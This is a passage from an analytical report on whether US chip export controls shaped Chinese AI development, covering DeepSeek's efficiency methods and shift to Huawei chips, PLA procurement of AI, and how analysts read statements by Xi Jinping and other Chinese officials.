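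In the interview, he estimated that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute for the same result. He attributed the difference to less efficient model designs and less efficient use of data, though people often quote the estimate as a complaint about the controls. After almost two years of controls, he still thought the best Chinese laboratories were less efficient than the best foreign ones.

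### Necessity, thrift or a stockpile?

If export controls forced DeepSeek to become efficient, its methods should make up for what the controls restricted, and Chinese laboratories should be more efficient than American ones that can buy any chip. If DeepSeek was cutting costs as every laboratory does, American laboratories should have made similar gains at about the same time. If it succeeded because it had talented engineers and had bought chips before the controls, it should have done better than other Chinese companies under the same rules.

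American laboratories made similar gains. Google researchers published mixture-of-experts language models years before the controls, and Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the method. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, although Zhao and colleagues say no large open model had used it before V3. Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model similar to Sonnet should have cost roughly $10 million by the time of V3. He put V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models. Amodei supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, so his account is not neutral.

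Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, provides a more independent comparison. Its index combines results from many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
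| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 15 points more than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute, even though no export control had forced OpenAI to economize. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, and it took about 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). DeepSeek's updated R1, released about two months earlier, used slightly less compute and scored slightly higher, but the difference in scores is well within Epoch's margin of error. Any efficiency advantage that the shortage gave DeepSeek over OpenAI was small.

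Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, does seem more efficient than GPT-5. It scored within two points of GPT-5 using about an eleventh of the compute. But Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot had five more months to learn from other laboratories' work. OpenAI also had enough compute to use more of it for a small improvement.

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had a stockpile of about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls, and DeepSeek used A100s for trial runs in developing R1. The stockpile helps to explain how DeepSeek built an experienced team early, but DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia began selling only after the controls.

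Other Chinese companies soon caught up with DeepSeek, whose lead over domestic rivals had disappeared by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek had helped them by publishing its methods. Baidu also used a mixture-of-experts design for its ERNIE 4.5 model and trained it on 2,016 H800s, almost the same number as DeepSeek. An exceptional team may have found the methods first, but other companies could use them without one.

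Ordinary cost-cutting explains most of DeepSeek's methods. The chip shortage probably made DeepSeek more eager to save compute and led to some of its work on communication between chips, while the stockpile of chips gave it a head start.

Even if the controls had prompted all of these inventions, they would not necessarily have brought China closer to the frontier. If a new method doubles what a laboratory gets from each chip, and an American laboratory with ten times as many chips adopts it too, the American laboratory still has ten times as much effective compute. DeepSeek's efficiency gains would narrow the gap only if American laboratories could not use them or benefited less from extra compute.

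### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Chinese developers may also have saved compute by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This lets a developer avoid repeating some of the work that went into the original model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and in January 2025 it said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. On 23 April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale.

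DeepSeek replies that it has not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI's models, though the web pages it trained V3 on contain many answers written by ChatGPT.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training process that would not have required outputs from American models. DeepSeek generated about 600,000 reasoning examples with its own models and kept those with correct answers. Human annotators helped prepare the first examples. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning of o1, the model R1 was meant to match, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But this is the company's own description, and it doesn't rule out that other teams or later models relied on Claude or ChatGPT.

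If the accusations against Moonshot and MiniMax are right, part of what looks like Chinese efficiency is American research obtained cheaply. That would weaken the claim that chip shortages made Chinese companies more inventive. The companies would also find it harder to overtake their American rivals, since they would depend on those rivals' models for some of their training data.

### V4 and the move to Huawei

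DeepSeek launched a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. With a text of a million tokens, it needs 27 per cent as much calculation per new token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much memory for stored attention data. DeepSeek also reorganised how it divided work among its chips, and then removed the limit on how many machines a token could reach. Its new communication method makes models run 50 to 73 per cent faster, and DeepSeek has tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

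Huawei says that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the full 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). A technical paper, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), also covers post-training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware. Post-training usually takes much less computing than the main training run, and it accounted for only 0.2 per cent of V3's training hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, says that Chinese chips run models well but still struggle with training.

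DeepSeek is now investing more in Huawei's system. On 30 September 2026 it released versions of several of its main software tools for Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. It may happen sooner. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper whose industry sources say DeepSeek will train its next model on Ascend chips. A successful main training run on Huawei chips would be much stronger evidence of independence from Nvidia than anything announced so far.

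Rewriting software for the Ascend is a clearer response to American policy than mixture of experts or compressed attention. DeepSeek would have had little reason to make that effort if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best American models by three to six months in reasoning. Epoch AI reached a similar figure in May 2026 by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The change is too small to show that the gap is widening, but the gap is not closing quickly.

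Open models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese ones, since American companies publish some open models and Chinese companies keep some closed. But most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In one week of April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag, because developers can train their models on similar questions.

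### A shortage of chips is not a lack of ambition

DeepSeek used its more efficient methods to train a bigger model on more data, rather than simply to use less compute. V4's larger version uses about a third more parameters per token than V3, and DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens, so the main training run took roughly three times as much computation.

The controls therefore limited DeepSeek's clusters and changed how its engineers worked, but there is much less evidence that they changed its ambition. High-Flyer was buying thousands of AI chips before the controls, and Liang's stated goal of AGI did not depend on the controls. If the United States let DeepSeek buy more chips, it would probably train larger models, but that would not mean it had become more eager to compete. A small, cheap model would not show that DeepSeek had given up on the frontier either, because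 a company that wants to race but cannot get enough chips will also build small, cheap models.

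## Has US pressure driven Chinese military AI?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had orders to prepare for AI in warfare five years before the US chip controls of October 2022. The controls therefore cannot be why the PLA began preparing, though earlier American military programmes might be. The controls may still have changed where the PLA gets its technology and how closely China's civilian AI companies work with the state.

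### Intelligentized warfare and military-civil fusion

Chinese doctrine describes military modernization in three overlapping phases. Mechanization brings modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization connects them with networks and sensors. Intelligentization adds AI, mainly to help commanders make sense of data and act on it faster than the enemy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA plans to paralyse an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, and hopes AI will help find their weak points.

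In his October 2017 speech to the Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He also set 2020 as the deadline for basic mechanization, so the PLA was taking on intelligentization, the third phase of its modernization, before it had finished mechanization, the first. In July 2019 the government's defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

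Military-civil fusion is the policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between the civilian and military sectors. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms manufacturers to make civilian goods as well. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) dates the current policy to 2007, under President Hu Jintao. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. He wants civilian technology to reach the armed forces and China's inefficient state arms companies to face competition for contracts.

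Those companies would be inefficient whatever the United States did, but American conduct may still have encouraged military-civil fusion. The United States and Europe stopped selling China weapons after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, which gave the PLA a reason to draw on civilian industry. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai note in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Chinese planners also borrowed ideas from the Pentagon's ties with American companies and universities.

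### Were American military programmes the trigger?

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Hu introduces military-civil fusion | |
| November 2014 | | Pentagon announces the Third Offset |
| 2015 | Xi makes fusion a national strategy | |
| April 2017 | | Pentagon starts Project Maven |
| July 2017 | National AI plan includes defence | |
| October 2017 | Xi tells the PLA to speed up intelligentization | |
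| October 2022 | | Chip controls |

The Third Offset relied on robots, autonomous systems and AI to keep the American military ahead. Project Maven used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video, at first for the war against Islamic State. Maven began only six months before Xi's speech, and PLA officers were already writing about AI by then, so it probably did more to confirm their views than to form them. The Third Offset is more likely to have shaped those views, because it came three years before the speech. But it cannot explain military-civil fusion, which Hu had introduced seven years before the Third Offset.

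Chinese military writers followed the Third Offset closely. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of their publications, Kania found that they worried it would open a new gap between the Chinese and US militaries. AlphaGo also impressed them, because a program that could beat the best Go players might help to plan a battle. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and warned that China faced "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap. In a 2021 study of military contracts, CSET found that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI.

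The PLA has long revised its plans after watching other countries fight. M. Taylor Fravel shows in *Active Defense* (2019) that the American victory over Iraq in 1991 led China to adopt a new military strategy in 1993, built around high-technology war. The victory had shown that the PLA was out of date, even though American forces were not fighting China or trying to hold back its technology. A future war in which AI proved decisive would probably have the same effect.

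Ambition also plays a part. McFaul and colleagues say that China's leaders hope military-civil fusion will let the PLA match and eventually surpass the American military. Many Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to do so, because American superiority in older weapons may count for less in a new kind of war.

This makes purchases aimed at the United States hard to interpret. Breaking Defense's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* (2021) presents the contracts that CSET studied as an answer to the Pentagon's plan for combining its forces. They may well be, but China also wants the ability to take Taiwan by force, and for that it needs to find American submarines and disable American satellites whatever Washington does about AI. The contracts could reflect either fear of American intervention near China's coast or a desire to act there without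 interference, so they fit the spiral model and the deterrence model equally well.

### What the PLA is buying

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids and contract awards, though not the classified ones. For its 2021 study, CSET picked out 343 AI-related equipment contracts from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state arms companies had published in 2020. It put AI's share of the public contracts awarded between April and November of that year at about 1.9 per cent. CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. Common purchases included software for analysing intelligence and for predicting when equipment would need repair.

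McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. State-owned companies won the most valuable contracts, but 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies reporting no state ownership. The best known of these is iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and won 20 contracts.

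Probasco and colleagues looked at an earlier stage of buying, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Many requests were for small projects due within three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was still experimenting. They also noticed a persistent interest in detecting ships and submarines and in countering American satellites, but this is their judgement from reading the documents, as they did not count requests by purpose.

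Other requests had little to do with the United States. The PLA wanted AI to support commanders' decisions partly because it doubts the abilities of its own officers. It wanted cameras at the gates of its bases that could recognise people wearing masks. One unit asked for software to search payment records on phones for signs of gambling, possibly by its own soldiers.

### Did demand rise after October 2022?

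None of these counts shows that the chip controls increased the PLA's demand for AI. CSET's first study ends two years before the controls, and the later ones start shortly after them. The studies also can't be treated as a single series, because the researchers used different records and different definitions of AI. Comparing them directly would suggest that the number of contracts tripled, from 343 in eight months of 2020 to 1,039 in eight months of 2023, while annual spending fell by more than four fifths, from $1.6 billion to about $270 million. The $1.6 billion was an estimate of total spending, while the later figure only adds up published prices.

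In the later data, the number of awards between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. That is an increase of about 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give 16. Their data for early 2023 are incomplete. Both years also came after the controls, so the growth between them cannot show what effect the controls had. Chatbots improved a great deal over the same period, which may explain some of the growth.

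One study does cover both periods. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 procurement documents from 2019 to 2025. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies requested specific chip or computing equipment models 540 times, and that nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800. Nvidia created the A800 to comply with the October 2022 rules, so the requests for it must have come afterwards. The PLA also began to buy from a wider range of sources after the controls began. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies that included shell companies and other intermediaries.

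The study shows that the PLA still wanted American chips and went to more trouble to get them, but not that it wanted more AI than before. Nvidia says the quantities are too small to matter because advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. That is true of training a frontier model, but a laboratory can do useful military research with far fewer. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in May 2025 one PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures.

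Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who heads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". This suggests that the controls limited what his researchers could do. He added that the Chinese side was determined to close the gap, but the PLA had been trying to do that since long before the controls.

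### DeepSeek and Chinese chips

The PLA soon found uses for DeepSeek's models. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned them and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of tenders that mentioned DeepSeek over six months. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another tender was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco presented a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour.

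DeepSeek's models were free to download, strong for their cost and Chinese, so the PLA would have had good reason to use them even without American pressure. The US military was also turning to domestic AI companies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The controls had more effect on the PLA's choice of hardware. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek because its models can run on Huawei's weaker Ascend chips, which they say makes the armed forces less dependent on foreign suppliers. Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote the DeepSeek study, told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA had made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this. McFaul and Bresnick also say that many of the PLA's requests require domestic technology.

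Most armies would rather not depend on a likely enemy's chips, so the PLA would probably have moved towards Chinese hardware eventually. American export controls gave it less choice about the timing. The change is far from complete. Reuters looked at two years of patent applications from the PLA's defence university and seven universities with close military ties, and found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Some of the A100s may have arrived in China before the controls took effect.

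Some Chinese officers doubt that DeepSeek is ready for combat. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that its R1 model was too large for small unmanned vehicles. They found that V3 suited such vehicles better but sometimes made dangerous suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

### How each side's policy justifies the other's

Washington cites military-civil fusion as a reason for its export controls. The Commerce Department defended the October 2022 rules partly by saying that the PLA had used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and fusion implies that a chip sold to a civilian company could end up in a military laboratory. Beijing says that the United States is using national security as an excuse to hold China back, and that China must therefore control its own core technologies. It directs companies towards Chinese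 chips and gives the state a larger role in supplying those chips. This makes it easier for American officials to argue that selling to a Chinese company means selling to the PLA.

Procurement records support part of the American argument. PLA units use models from civilian companies, and DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips. Washington also cannot easily solve the problem by blacklisting individual suppliers. Only 8 per cent of the 273 companies and institutes that CSET identified as AI suppliers in 2020 were on American sanctions or export control lists. McFaul and Bresnick use such evidence to argue for tighter controls, and they published their article two days before a House committee was due to discuss several bills on the subject.

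There is also evidence that dependence on Chinese hardware brings companies closer to the state. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells AI hardware to the PLA, builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips and advertises its domestic components. It belongs to a national programme for replacing foreign information technology. As Nvidia chips become harder to buy, other companies may also need the government's help to get computing power, and supplying the PLA is one way to win the government's favour.

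But private companies were working for the PLA well before October 2022. Most of the suppliers in CSET's 2020 data were private technology companies founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues are unsure whether even fusion policy explains the large number of private suppliers in their later data. The controls did not create the relationship between such companies and the state, though they may have made it closer.

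Kot's thesis on the security dilemma helps explain why neither government can easily reassure the other. Civilian and military AI use the same chips, and a model that translates customer emails can also translate intercepted messages. Kot argues that foreign governments find it harder to separate civilian from military activity when the state can press companies to serve its aims, and when civilian and military industries share people and technology. China has moved toward both under Xi.

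If a Chinese cloud company builds a large data centre to run a shopping assistant, American planners have to consider that the PLA could use it in a war, even if nobody in Beijing has thought of doing so. If Washington then cuts off the company's chips, Chinese officials see an attack on an ordinary business and have little reason to believe American assurances that the controls are aimed only at the PLA. Chinese planners cannot safely treat American AI as civilian either, because Google worked on Project Maven until its employees protested in 2018, and several of the leading American AI companies now have Pentagon contracts.

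Kot's evidence covers only the American half of this process. He does not test whether the controls then pushed China towards closer fusion, and he cautions that he studied only one case. Growing hostility between the two countries could explain both American distrust of Chinese companies and the controls.

### An agreement about nuclear weapons

R. David Edelman writes in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that around 2020 serious defence officials in both countries suspected the other of putting AI in or near its nuclear command system. Each was preparing for something that the other may never have intended. Unofficial talks between experts continued when the governments were barely speaking, and helped bring about an agreement in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear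 weapons.

The statement is short and includes no way to verify compliance. It covers only the decision to launch, so either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might rely heavily on that advice. It also doesn't limit AI in conventional weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a broader set of principles for military AI at a conference in Seoul.

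China also gave up little by accepting a limit on automated nuclear launches, since the public contracts from 2020 contain no evidence that it wanted them. Still, it had usually avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces with the United States, and it accepted the limit two years after the chip controls began. Sixteen days after China accepted it, Washington added 140 more companies to the Entity List.

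## What do Chinese leaders say drives them, and how far can outsiders rely on it?

China's spending and weapons purchases often fit several motives equally well, so analysts also study what Chinese leaders say about AI. Xi Jinping has twice led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party. He and his ministers also return to the subject in speeches and articles. The Party edits most of this material before publishing it, and its leaders know that foreigners read it.

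### How analysts read official texts

Analysts assessing Chinese statements about AI pay most attention to the rank of the source. Officials throughout China have to follow Xi's speeches and the decisions of the Party's Central Committee. The State Council turns these into national plans, such as the 2017 AI plan, and ministries write narrower ones, often with funding. Commentators in Party newspapers explain policy but rarely make it. Company executives have the least authority, and one who promises AGI may be speaking to investors.

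Lower-ranking authors mostly repeat their superiors. In June 2026 a commentator in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, quoted Xi on the need to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. Xi had used the same sentence in October 2018, so the quotation is not by itself a sign of growing concern. Analysts therefore look for new phrases, and for old ones that officials have stopped using.

They also check how ministries act on a phrase. In spring 2023 the Politburo endorsed the development of 通用人工智能, the ambiguous term for AGI. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that the industry ministry then backed projects that aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips, and grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The ministry evidently did not think the Politburo wanted it to build superintelligence.

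The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An outside expert lectures on one subject, and Xi then gives a speech. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu on the purposes of these meetings, which include sending signals to lower officials, building agreement among the leaders and polishing their image. A session shows that the leaders consider a subject important, but they cover eight or nine subjects a year. In October 2019 Xi led a session on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, and told officials to occupy the commanding heights of that field as well.

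Translation can change how aggressive a speech sounds. In April 2025 Xi spoke of 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. CSET translates this as "seize this critical moment and win superiority", while Sinocism, Bill Bishop's newsletter on Chinese politics, has "seize the initiative and gain the advantage". The first sounds like a bid for dominance, while the second is something a trade minister in almost any country might say. The word translated as "superiority" or "advantage", 优势, can mean anything from a modest edge to superiority, and Xi did not say over whom he wanted it.

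Even official translations of Xi's words differ. In a short report from the same session, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), Xi asks China to "uphold" self-reliance. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), published two days later, uses "achieve" instead, which suggests that China is not yet self-reliant. The Chinese verb, 坚持, is closer to "uphold" or "persist in".

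The word 安全 causes more trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". Xi called for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 in both 2018 and 2026. DigiChina translated the 2018 phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while the official English text of the 2026 speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), has "safe, secure and controllable". Someone who read only the English might see a new interest in safety, though the Chinese wording had not changed.

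Officials also choose what to release and when. Xinhua publishes summaries of the study sessions, and DigiChina notes that state media often give much less detail in English. Xi addressed a session on the digital economy in October 2021, but the Party journal *Qiushi* did not publish the text until three months later (translated in Xi, 2022, *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy*). The journal's editors called it the "main part" of the speech, and outsiders cannot tell what they cut. Analysts therefore should not infer much from what a published account omits. For example, Xinhua's summary of the 2018 AI session contains nothing about the armed forces, although the 2017 plan had listed defence among AI's uses.

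### Why reassuring words prove little

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can send whether or not they are true, from indices, which are harder to fake because they are tied to what the state wants or can do. A promise not to race is a signal. China would have reason to make it if it did not want to race, but also if it was racing and wanted its rivals to relax.

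Such a promise should change anyone's mind very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing to superintelligence. Suppose also that China would give a reassuring speech 95 per cent of the time if it was not racing and 90 per cent of the time if it was. After hearing the speech, the analyst should raise the chance that China is not racing from 50 per cent to 51. Now suppose that China lets foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, which it would do 40 per cent of the time if it was not racing and 10 per cent if it was. The chance that it is not racing rises to about 80 per cent.

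Boasts are also weak evidence of a leader's motives. A leader who wants officials to work harder has good reason to tell them that the nation's future depends on their work, whether the subject is AI or blockchain. Analysts who discount Xi's talk of cooperation but take his talk of advantage at face value apply a double standard.

A statement is better evidence of a leader's motives when it causes him political trouble at home. In July 2025 Xi complained that too many provinces were investing in AI, which embarrassed officials who thought they were doing what he wanted. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on" in AI, which was at odds with propaganda about Chinese success. But that admission is weaker evidence than the complaint, because Communist leaders have long used China's backwardness to rally the country.

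### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

Xi's two AI sessions are the best material for comparing his language over time, because the setting and publisher were the same. The first took place on 31 October 2018, six months after the ZTE ban, so it is a poor guide to what Xi would have said without American restrictions. But it came before the United States blacklisted Huawei and four years before the chip controls.

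When Xi spoke about AI in 2018, he spent the most time on what it could do for China. He said the economy was moving from fast growth to "high-quality development" and needed new sources of growth. He wanted AI used in education, medicine, housing and elderly care, and wanted officials to use it for public security and to predict what people would ask of the government. He also called AI a means to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He said scientists should venture into the "no man's land" beyond existing research, and China should keep the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands".

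Xi's priorities had shifted by the second session, on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's headline now mentioned self-reliance. Xi named high-end chips and foundational software, such as operating systems, as the technologies to master, and asked for a hardware and software system that China could control by itself. He wanted the state to mobilize resources nationwide. He called the risks of AI "unprecedented", where in 2018 he had spoken only of "potential risks", and he asked for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies. He also described AI as an international public good and promised to help developing countries with it, an offer that does not appear in Xinhua's summary of the 2018 session.

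ChatGPT's release and DeepSeek's success, among other things, came between the two sessions, so the chip controls cannot explain every change, but they explain the emphasis on chips well. If Xi had only become more ambitious about AI, he might also have put more stress on talent, algorithms and basic research, but he had covered all three in 2018. He mostly added things that the United States had denied China or could deny it, as Huawei learned when it lost Google's services.

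Foreign readers drew strong conclusions from both sessions. On the day of the first, Bishop (2018) wrote that the Party clearly saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, and that the winner would have huge economic, social and military advantages. Xi did speak of holding the high ground in core technologies, and he said AI was affecting the structure of international politics. But the published summary doesn't mention military advantages, so those are Bishop's inference.

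### What Xi said in 2026

On 20 January 2026, Xi addressed ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. Technology websites focused on his description of AI as an "epoch-making technological transformation". Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) took the phrase from the *South China Morning Post*, and TechRadar took it from Tom's Hardware, so the three reports amount to one source.

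Xi's speech covered the whole five-year plan, and he mentioned AI together with quantum computing and biotechnology. Analysts who followed the rest of the speech emphasized other themes. According to Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026), his overarching goal was to strengthen Chinese manufacturing. Cao Desheng's *Good start for new five-year plan stressed* (2026), in the state newspaper *China Daily*, reported that Xi saw opportunities alongside growing risks and uncertainty. *Qiushi* did not publish a text until 30 April, a hundred days after the speech, when most foreign readers had lost interest.

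Ten days after the Party School speech, Xi led a Politburo session on "future industries". CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) records that he urged officials to use China's comparative advantages and make steady progress. A leader would hardly talk this way if he thought one of those industries was about to decide everything.

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, to an audience full of foreign delegates. He said that AI must always remain under human control and should be a symphony of international cooperation instead of one country's "solo performance". He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced that a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had begun work in Shanghai. Near the end of the Chinese version, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*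 (2026), he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to prevent loss of control.

The Chinese text does not contain the words "competition" or "self-reliance". Xi had used both ideas freely with the Politburo, so he evidently adjusts his language to his audience. But he does not talk about cooperation only to foreigners, since he also told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could benefit all humanity. The Politburo summary was public, which makes the comparison less revealing. Xinhua published it two days before the date on CSET's translation.

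In Shanghai Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls. His own regulators were considering similar restrictions. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, notes that ten days before the speech Reuters had reported talks between officials and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. China had also tightened its control over technology deals abroad that month. Restricting its best models would lose Chinese companies customers and make it harder for Xi to present China as the champion of open AI, so a decision to do it would be much better evidence of his priorities than the speech.

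### Ding Xuexiang and Chen Yixin

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads the Party commission that oversees science and technology, so his views matter. In early 2025 he said China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". That January he also told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control.

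The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate cites Ding's rejection of unrestrained competition as evidence that China is not racing. The Believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to calm Americans. Both read too much into it. Ding would probably have said the same thing whether or not China was racing, and the remark rules out little, because every government considers its own competition restrained. It would be stronger evidence if he had repeated it to provincial officials who were asking for money, or if his commission had turned down a large AI project because of it.

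Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was addressing a mainly domestic audience when he listed six dangers from AI in a long article, which the journal of China's internet regulator posted on 13 September 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* gives them in order: threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, monopolies that hold back other countries' technology, strains on social governance, and changes in warfare. On political security, Chen warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. On warfare, he cited the use of AI in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

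Under his fourth danger, the most relevant here, he accused countries with a lead in AI, without naming the United States, of using "national security" as a pretext for entity lists, technology controls and closed models. In the same article he called for more Chinese research on chips, development tools and applications, treating self-reliance as the answer to the threat of American restrictions. He also treated American progress as a threat. According to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the new dangers to network security.

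English-language state media made Chen's article sound milder. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates him as calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition", though the Chinese word, 主战场, literally means "main battlefield". *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reduces this to "a key area", and its headline mentions risk control but not competition.

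Chen's job affects what he emphasizes. When other leaders feel threatened, a security minister gains influence, just as a chip company gains subsidies. Much of the article's material is also old. Its quotation from Xi on the initiative in global technological competition comes from the 2018 session. The section on dangers contains more new material and suggests that the security services see foreign AI as a weapon others may turn on the Party.

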